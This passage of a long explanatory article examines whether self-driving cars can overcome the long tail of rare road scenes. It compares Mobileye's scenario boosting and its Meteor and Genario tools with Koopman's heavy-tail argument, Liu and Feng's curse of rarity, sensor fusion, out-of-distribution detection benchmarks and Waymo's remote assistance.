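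The companion post wrongly cites the Chinchilla law, a scaling law for language models, as evidence that real exponents are below 0.1. In the 2022 Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted exponents of about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, plus a constant loss that no scaling removes. The values below 0.1 match an earlier study of language models by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, whose formula had no such constant. With an exponent of 0.28, cutting the removable loss 10,000-fold would take about 10¹⁴ times the data, which is still hopeless but far less than the 10⁴⁰ times implied by an exponent of 0.1. Neither study measured how often a car misses an obstacle.

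The proof's setup also rules out the ability supporters of scale count on, which is generalizing from one rare example to another. The proof concerns a small network with one hidden layer. In its data, 90% of the examples are of one common type, whose label is decided by a coin toss. Each rare example has a fixed label, and these labels may be chosen independently at random, so learning one rare example doesn't help with the next. CLIP's results on ObjectNet suggest that real scenes have more in common than these examples do.

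The appendix's treatment of noise also has a gap. In the ideal network it constructs, the neurons that handle rare examples stay off when a common example comes in. These neurons receive no updates while off, so common examples should stop disturbing them once training has separated the two kinds of input. Yet in the appendix's argument, the noise still builds up throughout training. The argument may describe the early stages well, but it does not establish that learning must stay this slow.

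### Training against the worst class of scene

Mobileye's alternative starts by changing the training objective. Suppose a fallen motorcyclist lies facing traffic in one scene out of a million, and the model always fails there. Suppose it also fails in one of every 10,000 other scenes. Its average failure rate is about 101 in a million, and fixing the motorcyclist failure would lower that only to 100. Training that minimises the average therefore puts almost no weight on this failure, even though the car would hit every such motorcyclist.

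Freund and Schapire's classical boosting collects the examples a model gets wrong, gives them more weight, trains again and repeats, which pushes down the largest loss on any single example. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) contrasts this goal with the average loss that deep learning usually minimises. Boosting has two serious drawbacks for driving. If somebody has labelled a litter bin as a pedestrian, a correct model will always be marked wrong on that picture, and boosting will keep giving that picture more weight. Boosting also cannot go beyond the training set, which may contain only two or three fallen motorcyclists.

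Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a compromise that they call scenario boosting. For a model f with parameters θ, it solves

min over θ, max over s, of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s).

Here s is a named class of scene, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) produces variations of it. The loss ℓ is averaged over the variations within each class, and the model is then trained on the class with the highest average. One mislabelled picture among 200 variations barely affects the average, but a model that fails on most of the 200 has a real weakness.

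The result depends on how finely scenes are divided into classes. If one class contained all driving, the objective would be the ordinary average, and if every picture were its own class, it would again be boosting. "Pedestrian" is probably too broad to expose a problem with hidden legs, while "pedestrian in a long coat behind a red car at dusk" may describe only one picture. The posts give no rule for choosing how broad a class should be. The objective also doesn't account for how often a class occurs, so training could focus on a scene that almost never happens, possibly with worse results on a more common one.

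### From a hypothesis to retrieved cases

Mobileye's tool for finding these classes, Meteor, searches millions of hours of recordings from different countries and kinds of weather. For each clip, a vision-language model has already written a description of about 120 words, scored properties such as visibility and rarity, and classified the weather and road layout. Meteor can therefore search by text, visual similarity or score, for example for night scenes with a rarity score above 6.

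In *Driving The Long Tail*, Meteor analyzes the current model's failures on the training set and proposes a cause. In one example involving pedestrians, it hypothesized that the model relies on a head, torso and legs in the usual arrangement, and gives too little weight to a visible person when clothing or something in the foreground hides part of the body. Meteor then generated five search phrases, including "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person".

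Meteor runs the searches, reranks the results and picks the most informative ones. If the model's loss on these pictures is significantly higher than its average loss, it accepts the hypothesis and passes samples to training. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) gives a similar example with small, low obstacles that blend into the road. Mobileye does not try to train against what it calls "black swans", combinations of rare conditions that will essentially never recur.

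The check on new pictures is the best part of the method, but it is a weak test of what causes the failures. Partly hidden people are harder for any model to detect, so an above-average loss does not show that missing legs are the problem. A better comparison would use people who are equally hidden but whose legs are visible. If "most informative" means the pictures the model is least certain about, picking them before measuring the loss would also make almost any hypothesis look correct.

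Meteor also depends on its vision-language model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat a reproducible failure as one that the tool can name, so a failure that is hard to describe may never become a class. If the vision-language model describes an overturned lorry as a wall, a search for overturned lorries will probably miss the clip.

### How well automatic discovery works

Mobileye has not published Meteor's accuracy, but researchers have tested simpler tools of the same kind on public data. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example of the problem. Some models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss the condition in patients who have no drain yet. Hospitals may not record which images show a drain, so developers cannot simply look up the patients without one.

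To find such groups, Domino first converts each image into numbers with a model like CLIP. It then clusters the images by these numbers, their correct labels and the tested model's predictions, so that a cluster tends to contain similar images with the same kind of error. To name a cluster, it averages its images' numbers, subtracts the average for the class and looks for the phrase closest to what remains. For pictures of lorries, the subtraction should remove "lorry" and leave whatever is unusual about the group.

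To test this, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known group on which the model did badly. Domino found the known group in 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. For rare groups in photographs, its first choice of name was correct 34.7% of the time, and the correct name was among its first ten 57.4% of the time. These groups were only mildly rare, each making up between 1% and 10% of its class. Overturned lorries are a far smaller share of lorries. Eyuboglu and colleagues say that weaker patterns need better methods, and warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security about the groups it misses.

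A tool can also flag a group that isn't a problem. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 pictures and asked them to work out where an object detector was failing. The detector was looking for aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from a newer tool called PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the detector's errors. Each student wrote 12 descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", and the researchers collected more pictures that matched each one. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those pictures was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

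Johnson and colleagues found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The students' descriptions were right 35% of the time when based on random errors, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino, and only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. So a simple tool did help, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino would have sent engineers after the wrong pictures. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that collects pictures of stop signs in snow when snow was never the problem. Retraining on them would waste effort and might make the model worse elsewhere.

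Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the pictures in a group. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all groups from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the tools pick out errors. A tool may show 15 pictures of broccoli on pizza that the detector missed and leave out a hundred that the detector got right. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from the two tools.

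The study was small, and a Mobileye engineer knows more about driving failures than a student knows about a giraffe detector. But its main lesson, that developers need to test an explanation on new pictures before acting on it, still applies to Meteor, which runs such tests automatically. Johnson and colleagues could not check 44 of their descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching pictures for each, although the objects were common. This will happen much more often with very rare road scenes.

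### Generating scenes when recordings run out

When Meteor finds too few recordings, Mobileye uses a second tool, Genario, to make synthetic video. Genario starts from a failure that Meteor has identified, places similar obstacles in other positions and on other roads, and varies the light and weather. A handful of clips of debris on a dry road could become hundreds of scenes that include rain, snow and glare. Mobileye says these scenes are meant to add to real recordings, not replace them.

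Generated scenes also make it easier to test a suspected cause of failure. Engineers could show a model the same pedestrian with and without visible legs and change nothing else, which real recordings almost never allow. But a generator also learns from recordings, and it may be least realistic for scenes missing from them. A perception model might then learn to recognise generated overturned lorries and still miss real ones. Developers can check for this only with real examples kept out of training, so they still need some recordings of each scene. The posts do not report such a test.

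Mobileye also simulates driving to train its planning system, rather than perception, in how other road users react. According to MarketBeat's summary of a January 2026 investor call, Shashua claimed that the company's simulators can provide a billion hours of this training overnight.

### What Mobileye has reported so far

Mobileye has a commercial interest in convincing customers that competitors who rely on scale will improve too slowly. It sells its self-driving system to carmakers and plans to launch its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). Its argument could still be right, but the posts of May 2026 contain no measured gain in safety, not even a comparison of the failure rate on hidden pedestrians before and after training.

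The company's other figures do not fill the gap. In April, Mobileye (2026) said that a test car with its SuperVision driver-assistance system had met its targets for mean time between failures on a drive of more than 2,000 kilometres. That measure is an average, which the posts call necessary but not sufficient. Even if the car had no failures in 2,000 kilometres, its true rate could plausibly be as high as one failure every 670 kilometres. The drive also took place before Mobileye presented Meteor, and the announcement does not connect the two.

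In July, Shashua said there was "no open scientific problem" left in the software Mobileye was developing, according to Bloomberg's *Mobileye Founder Stepping Down as CEO After Volatile Run* (2026). On the same day, he told investors on Mobileye's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that members of the public had begun test rides in Hamburg in vehicles with the company's system and safety drivers on board. Neither statement includes a failure rate, so the case for Meteor still depends on the reasoning behind it and on experiments with simpler tools.

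Mobileye's approach also depends on how far each patch transfers and whether developers can address every class of failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail "huge" but "enumerable", while other researchers expect new kinds of rare scenes to keep appearing.

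## The view that new kinds of rare case keep appearing

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, doubts that developers can fix every kind of rare scene. He argues that there may be so many kinds that, even if every fix worked, fixing the ones a developer has seen would barely change how often a car meets one it cannot handle.

### Koopman's argument

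Koopman argued for this view in a 2018 position paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, which he summarised in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He describes a "drive/fail/fix" process, in which engineers drive until the car fails, fix the failure and drive on. He argues that this process may never make the car acceptably safe if surprises on the road have a heavy tail.

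*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers would fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Testing over the same distance would reveal about 1% of them, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

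Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many rare cases contain nothing unusual. For example, a car should stop for a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, let the person cross and then go. But if the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car must wait until the worker turns it round. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on how they are combined.

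Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data. He also holds that any mistake an automated vehicle makes is an edge case by definition, unless its equipment is faulty. Under this second definition, the claim that edge cases will never run out means only that automated vehicles will keep making mistakes, which nobody disputes. In his slides, Koopman says that most of the remaining risk comes from kinds of failure that are each too rare for testing to reveal, which is a more substantial claim because it could be false.

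### Two worlds with the same failure rate

In a smaller version of Koopman's comparison, a car in world A has 10 types of failure, and each occurs once per million miles. In world B it has 10,000 types, and each occurs once per billion miles. The car fails once every 100,000 miles in both worlds, so a developer who looks only at the failure rate cannot tell them apart.

If a type of failure occurs at random an average of λ times per mile, the chance that it has not appeared after m miles is e^(−λm). If engineers then patch every type they have seen, and each patch completely removes its own type and no other, e^(−λm) is also the expected share of that type's original failure rate that remains.

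After 10 million miles in world A, each type has occurred about ten times. The chance of having missed any particular type is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so engineers can patch practically all of them. In world B, engineers see about 100 of the 10,000 types over the same distance, and patching those leaves 99% of the failure rate. After a billion miles, about 37% remains, and the car still fails about once every 270,000 miles. Removing 99% of the failures takes 4.6 million miles in world A and 4.6 billion in world B.

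Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) shows the mileage a large robotaxi company can reach. In world B, 200 million miles would leave 82% of the failure rate in place. The 82% is not an estimate for Waymo, because nobody outside the company can count its failure types. But if real roads resembled world B, even Waymo's mileage would be too small to remove most of the failure rate.

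World B has no long tail in the usual sense, since all its types are equally common. Liu and Feng, unlike Koopman, argue that the shape of the distribution is not essential, and that the difficulty comes from the rarity of dangerous events in an environment with very many variables. The calculation supports their point about the shape, but rarity alone would not keep the failure rate high, because the rate also depends on the number of types. If world B had only 10 types, each occurring once per billion miles, the car would fail once every 100 million miles.

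Real roads probably mix common and rare types of case, so the remaining risk would fall quickly at first and then more slowly. If the tail is as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume, and patches are still perfect, each tenfold increase in miles would remove only about 37% of the remaining risk.

### How a developer could tell the worlds apart

A developer does not have to drive a billion miles to find out which world a car is in. I. J. Good published a suitable estimate in 1953 and credited its main idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a developer has recorded N failures and sorted them into types, and n₁ of those types have occurred exactly once. Then

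P(the next failure is of a new type) ≈ n₁/N.

There are probably many more types of failure to come if nearly every failure so far has been the only one of its type, but few if nearly every type has come up repeatedly.

After 10 million miles, a car would have failed about 100 times in either world. In world A, the failures would be of 10 types, each seen about ten times, so n₁ would almost certainly be 0 and the estimate would be 0%. In world B, about 99 of the 100 failures would each be the only one of its type, so the estimate would be 99%. With 100 failures, the estimate's typical error is at most about ten percentage points, so it would easily distinguish the two worlds.

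Patching distorts the count, however. If engineers fix each failure as soon as it appears and the fix works, no type occurs twice, and the estimate is 100% in both worlds. The developer therefore needs to keep one version of the software unpatched, run it on recordings or in shadow mode, and count its failures. Koopman, in *Coverage Driven Metrics* (2020), suggests a simpler measure, the rate at which new edge cases turn up. If a million miles pass without one, he says, further driving is of little use for finding them, but some may remain. Unseen types could still plausibly cause up to three failures per million miles in total.

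The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts the failures. Suppose a car misses an overturned lorry in rain and later an overturned van at dusk. If these count as two types, each has occurred once, and the road looks like world B. If they count as one type, "vehicle on its side", it has occurred twice, and the road looks more like world A. The most useful rule here is to group two failures together if a patch for one also fixes the other.

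### What changes if patches transfer

So far, each patch has fixed only one type. Suppose instead that the 10,000 types in world B fall into families of k related types, and that a patch for any member fixes the whole family. Engineers then need to see only one member of each family. Since a family appears k times as often as a single type, the share of the failure rate left after m miles is e^(−km/10⁹).

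| Types cured by one patch (k) | Left after 10 million miles | Left after 100 million miles | Left after 1 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.005% | practically none |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | practically none | practically none |

The bottom row is world A. The road still has 10,000 types, but they form only 10 families, each appearing about once per million miles. A tenfold increase in transfer helps as much as a tenfold increase in driving. Koopman and Mobileye could therefore agree on how many rare scenes there are but disagree about whether patching works, because they expect different values of k.

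The forum post *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* takes the pessimistic view that repeated fixing will never bring the failure rate close to zero. It argues that a space with many dimensions has exponentially many corners, and that each rare problem is so different from the others that "patching one won’t fix the others", which amounts to setting k to 1. The conclusion follows if k is 1, but the number of corners does not show that it is. Fifty ordinary features of a car's surroundings can form 19,600 different combinations of three. A network that has learned to recognise a lorry in any position, lighting or background has dealt with many of these at once, although it may have learned nothing about who is holding a stop sign.

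### New failures from patches and new places

Patches can also cause new failures. In world A this risk is tolerable because each patch removes a failure that happens once per million miles, but in world B each patch removes one that happens only once per billion miles. If a patch in world B introduces a failure that happens once per 100 million miles, the car becomes less safe, and a test drive of 10 million miles would miss the new failure about 90% of the time.

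Rerunning old tests does not solve this. In a 2019 paper excerpted on Koopman's blog, Koopman, Kane and Black apply the "pesticide paradox", an idea from software testing, to simulated driving. When engineers fix software until it passes a set of tests, they remove only the faults those tests can find, and the software may still fail in very slightly different situations. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, Koopman (2025) also warns that every software update or change in the surroundings could make earlier driving experience a poor guide to later performance.

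A company that takes its cars to a new city may meet types of failure that were absent from the old one. *Coverage Driven Metrics* describes a test car in Australia that had trouble with kangaroos because its software estimated an animal's distance by assuming that the animal's feet were on the ground, which is wrong when a kangaroo jumps. A billion miles of driving elsewhere might never have exposed this error. Koopman's later essay lists local customs that are just as hard to anticipate from another city, such as using chairs to reserve parking spaces. Seasons and holidays also bring new kinds of cases. In 2018, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, made the related complaint that it relies on a largely stable world.

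These changes also undermine the e^(−λm) formula, which assumes that failures occur independently. A snowstorm affects every car in a city at once, and Halloween costumes appear on one evening a year. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles between January and September without encountering either.

Waymo's recent problems show both effects. Its fleet has grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. On 4 July 2026, its robotaxis blocked junctions in San Francisco as a crowd left a fireworks show, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands. A Carnegie Mellon expert quoted in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix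 the problems* expects companies to find more edge cases as they scale.

This supports Koopman's view less than it first appears to. A fleet five times as large has five times as many failures a week at the same rate per mile, and news reports do not separate new types of failure from old ones. The fireworks were also predictable, since San Francisco holds a show on the same date every year. In a July letter quoted by Entrepreneur, a federal regulator similarly objected that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Failures in foreseeable scenes suggest that a developer's list is incomplete, but they do not show that completing it is impossible.

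### The curse of rarity

The two-worlds calculation assumes that engineers can fix any failure they have seen. Liu and Feng question this because of what they call the curse of rarity, in which the few examples that matter for safety get lost among ordinary ones during training.

Liu and Feng's theorem about noisy gradients covers part of the problem, but the average gradient also gets smaller as critical examples become rarer. Their longer preprint measures both effects with a signal-to-noise ratio, μ²/σ², where μ is the average gradient that training tries to estimate and σ² is the variance of the gradient across examples. On their assumptions, only critical examples contribute to μ, so μ is proportional to their share of the data. The variance stays about the same because ordinary examples still add noise. If critical examples become ten times rarer, μ falls to a tenth of its value and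 the ratio falls to a hundredth. Averaging over n examples multiplies the ratio by n, so a developer needs about a hundred times as many examples to estimate the gradient's direction equally well.

The problem gets worse as the cars improve. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a week and fails once every 100,000 miles, so engineers have about 100 failures a week to study. If they make the cars fail a tenth as often, they have only about ten, and those are likely to be harder to fix because they have already fixed the easy ones.

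Training only on critical data would remove most of the noise, but Liu and Feng point out that someone first has to define and find those data. Crashes alone are not enough, because the gradient has to reflect both failures and successes, so a car learning to avoid crashes also needs examples of near misses in which it succeeded. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly ordinary driving, with something to learn from only in the last seconds. Near misses are more common than crashes, however, so including them makes the useful examples less rare.

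If a perception system misses an object in one video frame, it may do no harm, but if it misses the object in many consecutive frames, it can cause a crash. Liu and Feng argue that such runs of errors are much rarer than single errors. Such runs are probably more common than this suggests, because errors in successive frames are not independent. A network that fails to recognise an overturned lorry in one frame will often fail in the next, since the picture has hardly changed.

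Liu and Feng make three proposals for addressing the problem. One is to improve generalisation, and they note that people learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. They argue that a machine would need to combine reasoning from sensor data with reasoning from expectations about the scene, citing a 2021 paper on the maturity of AI in safety-critical settings by Mary Cummings, a robotics researcher and former safety adviser to NHTSA. They see promise in language and vision-language models, although their output can include things that are not there. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because a learner driver has already spent 16 years or more seeing the world, but broad pretraining is meant to give a network something similar.

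### Can the list be closed?

Those who expect patching to work reply that rare types share structure. A caravan on its roof, an overturned lorry and a bus on its side count as three types if engineers list objects, but as one if they list the ability to see large obstacles in unusual positions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rely on this shared structure when they call the long tail enumerable. Koopman concedes part of the point in his 2018 abstract, where he writes that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help.

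The international standard ISO 21448 takes a similar approach. In Koopman's account, developers following it look for edge cases, reduce the risk from each and continue until they judge that they have covered enough. He thinks this works well for driver-assistance systems, because a system that prevents nine out of ten of the driver's mistakes is still useful, and the driver remains in charge for the tenth. A driverless car has to handle all ten situations itself, so missing a few edge cases matters much more.

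Waymo accepts that it cannot find every edge case on the road, and looks for more in simulation. Its simulated traffic reacts to what the car does, so if the car brakes for someone cutting across three lanes, the vehicles behind brake or swerve too. The company also runs an automated critic that looks for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars drive each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

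Koopman objects that driving a billion real miles both tests whether the car responds correctly and exposes it to whatever happens over that distance. Simulation can do the first cheaply, but it can expose the car only to situations it can build from its contents. A simulator can combine known objects in ways that no engineer has thought of, which should help with cases like the stop sign, but it will not show that a car misjudges kangaroos unless it contains jumping kangaroos.

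Koopman also doubts that a patch always fixes even the case it was made for. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour hard to remove. That explanation does not fit Waymo especially well, because the company rejects purely end-to-end systems and uses a separate layer to check the car's planned path.

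### What data would settle it

A developer could measure what is in dispute, starting with a discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct failure types against miles driven by one unchanged version of the software. In world A the curve would level off at 10 types within a few million miles, while in world B it would still look like a straight line after 100 million. The developer would have to fix the rule for sorting failures in advance and keep the detection method the same, because a better automated critic could make old failures look new.

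Separate curves for each city and season would show how many new types of rare scene appear when a car moves to a new place. If a car that had almost stopped finding new types in Phoenix also found few in its first winter in Boston, the rare scenes in the two cities would have much in common. If it found many, that would support Koopman. To measure whether fixing one failure helps with others, the developer could patch it and test the new version on recordings of other failures that weren't used in the patch. The developer could also test it on ordinary driving to check for new mistakes.

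No developer appears to have published a discovery curve for a deployed driving system, showing how often new kinds of rare case turn up as the miles accumulate. Nobody outside these companies can therefore tell whether new kinds are running out or continuing to appear. Koopman does not expect the list to be complete in the foreseeable future. He wants cars to detect when they have met something unfamiliar and remain safe anyway, which would make a complete list less important.

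## The view that a system can be safe without recognising every rare scene

Koopman's hope that a car can stay safe in a scene it does not recognise is close to how Waymo describes its own robotaxis. On this view, safety depends on the whole system, of which perception is one part. A car can avoid hitting an overturned lorry without identifying it, but it must detect that something solid is in its lane, or at least that it cannot interpret the scene, and then slow down, stop or request help.

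A company that takes this view has to argue that the system as a whole is safe. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes Waymo's version of a safety case, which is a formal explanation, backed by evidence, of how a company decides that its cars are safe enough to operate without a human driver.

### What each part adds

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. According to Waymo, lidar maps the surroundings in three dimensions, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. If an overturned lorry blocks the lane, lidar should register a large surface there even if the network that processes camera images was never trained on a lorry's roof from that angle. Lidar is less useful for judging whether an object matters, since a cloud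 of steam can also reflect the pulses.

The car also compares what it senses with a detailed stored map, which leaves more computing power for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign. The separate layer that checks the car's planned path can block one that risks a collision, but it is not fully independent. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model that generates the paths also produces signals for checking them. If an obstacle is missing from their shared description of the scene, both the model and the checking layer could miss it.

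The operational design domain removes some rare scenes, because a car that never drives in snow does not have to recognise a snowplough at work. Waymo classes its system as Level 4, which means that the car drives without human intervention, but only in set areas or conditions, and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. Companies can narrow the domain after a failure, as Waymo has done for floods and freeways. They can also widen it, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. But a domain can exclude only conditions that somebody can name in advance, and rare events such as a lorry overturning can still happen on any road inside it.

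### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla relies on cameras. Elon Musk, its chief executive, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 and dismissed the sensors as expensive and unnecessary (Fortune, 2025). Tesla also argues on safety grounds that extra sensors add ambiguity, because the car has to choose between the two readings if the radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not.

Simple rules for combining sensors trade missed obstacles against false braking. Suppose a camera and a lidar make independent errors, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and reports a non-existent obstacle once per 1,000 miles. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only one in a million but brakes unnecessarily about twice as often as with one sensor. If it brakes only when both report one, false braking nearly disappears, but the car misses about two obstacles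 in 1,000, compared with one for the camera alone.

A car without lidar still makes the camera's mistakes, and it has no lidar reading to check them against. Waymo's network combines camera, lidar and radar inputs over time, rather than choosing between separate conclusions from each sensor. It can therefore learn to rely more on radar in fog and more on cameras at a traffic light. But it has to learn this from examples, and the sensor disagreements that arise in rare scenes may be rare in training too.

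The one-in-a-million figure is also too low, because heavy rain can impair both sensors at once. If the lidar misses a tenth of the obstacles that the camera misses, together they miss one obstacle in 10,000, a hundred times as many as if their errors were independent. That is still a tenth of the camera's own miss rate.

There is little direct evidence. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said that when the company trained its models, visibility was far better with all three sensors than with any of them removed. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports this without figures and notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would favour Waymo. A year earlier, Thirumalai told Fortune that nobody could compare Waymo's system statistically with another because there were no comparable safety metrics. Mixed sensors have one advantage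 that doesn't depend on such a comparison. A camera-only car has no other kind of sensor to use when glare or dirt blinds its cameras, and Tesla's system has sometimes failed to detect that its cameras were impaired.

### Noticing an unfamiliar scene

Cautious behaviour helps only if something triggers it. Lidar can trigger it when an unknown object blocks the lane, but in other cases the perception system has to detect that its description of the scene may be wrong. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. Most detectors compute a score for each image or pixel and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

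The simplest detector uses the network's confidence. A classifier gives each class k a score zₖ and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). Its confidence is the largest probability. The table below uses invented scores for a network whose only classes are lorries, cars and sky.

| Scene | Scores (lorry, car, sky) | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright lorry | 6, 2, 1 | 98% | −6.0 |
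| Overturned lorry, doubtful answer | 2, 1.5, 1 | 51% | −2.7 |
| Unknown object, weak scores | 1, −3, −4 | 98% | −1.0 |
| Overturned white lorry mistaken for sky | 1, 0, 6 | 99% | −6.0 |

Suppose engineers set the threshold at 80%, so that the car slows down and requests help when confidence is lower. It will accept the upright lorry and raise an alarm for the first overturned one. It will also accept the unknown object. That object's scores are each 5 lower than the upright lorry's, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the confidence is the same.

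The energy score, E = −ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), keeps information that the confidence score discards. A higher value suggests a less familiar picture. With a threshold of −4, it flags both the low-confidence lorry and the unknown object. Neither score flags the white lorry, which the network classifies as sky with high confidence.

A third method uses the network's features, the list of numbers h that it computes from a picture before scoring the classes. From the training pictures, engineers calculate each class's average μₖ and the usual spread of the features, written as a matrix Σ. They then measure the squared distance (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ) to the nearest class, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the features usually vary little. The white lorry's features may lie far from those of any ordinary sky even though sky is the best match. This method also fails if the network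 gives the lorry the same features as sky.

Raising the confidence threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but also stops the car more often for ordinary ones. Because unfamiliar scenes are so uncommon, even a good detector's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those and 1% of ordinary scenes. Out of a million scenes, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 9,999 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

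### Results on road scenes

Two benchmarks test whether a detector can flag unfamiliar objects in pictures of roads. Fishyscapes has two parts: Static, with unfamiliar objects inserted artificially into street scenes, and Lost & Found, with small real objects on the road. *SAFe* (2026) describes SegmentMeIfYouCan as having one track for larger anomalies anywhere in the picture and another for small obstacles on the road surface. Researchers usually train the detector on Cityscapes, a collection of street pictures labelled with 19 classes, and then test whether it marks pixels that belong to none of them.

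The two main figures are average precision and the false positive rate at 95% recall. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of marked pixels that are anomalous. The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector marks when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

Basic methods of detecting anomalies do badly. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that, on a measure that counts whole objects, methods based on confidence and feature distance scored below 15 out of 100 on SegmentMeIfYouCan's larger anomalies and below 12 on its small obstacles. Mask2Anomaly, which assesses the picture by region, reached 69.8 on the small obstacles.

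Recent detectors are much better at marking pixels. *OoDDINO* (2025) and *LARAD* (2026) report the figures below for their own methods.

| Detector | Benchmark | Average precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LARAD* | SegmentMeIfYouCan, larger anomalies | 96.59% | 2.51% |
| *LARAD* | Fishyscapes Static | 97.97% | 0.04% |
| *OoDDINO* | Fishyscapes Static | 95.26% | 0.27% |
| *OoDDINO* | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 93.12% | 0.06% |

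Progress is uneven across tests. LARAD's average precision on Lost & Found is 77.81%, well below the 93.55% of PixOOD, an older method. Claims of the best result also need checking. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes its 75.01% on Lost & Found as the highest of all methods, although OoDDINO had reported 93.12% a year earlier.

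LARAD works on pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so a rate of 2.51% means about 26,000 wrongly marked pixels in an average picture. If they formed one square patch, it would be about 160 pixels wide, large enough to look like an obstacle. At 0.04%, the patch would be only about 20 pixels wide, but that rate comes from a test with pasted objects, which may be easier to spot than real ones.

A detector can also meet the 95% target while missing whole objects. If a fallen tree covers 50,000 pixels and a loose exhaust pipe covers 500, a detector that marks the whole tree and none of the pipe has caught 99% of the anomalous pixels. The benchmarks also leave out the scene that matters most here, an overturned lorry, because lorries are one of the 19 Cityscapes classes and so don't count as anomalies.

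OpenOOD, a benchmark for classifiers that label whole pictures, separates unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training classes from those that look very different. Detectors generally do worse on the pictures that resemble the training classes. This suggests they may also struggle to flag overturned lorries, which share most of their parts with upright ones.

### Asking a person

When a Waymo car is unsure, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. Agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can work if cars seldom send questions and don't all send them at once. The frequency of these questions is not public, and all seven companies surveyed for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the office of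 Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose it. Several said that a car that cannot reach an agent in time will often move to a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over.

People also give wrong answers. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and sent a query to an agent in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had been right to stop, but it did not act on its own reading of the scene or reject the agent's wrong answer.

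### The San Francisco power cut

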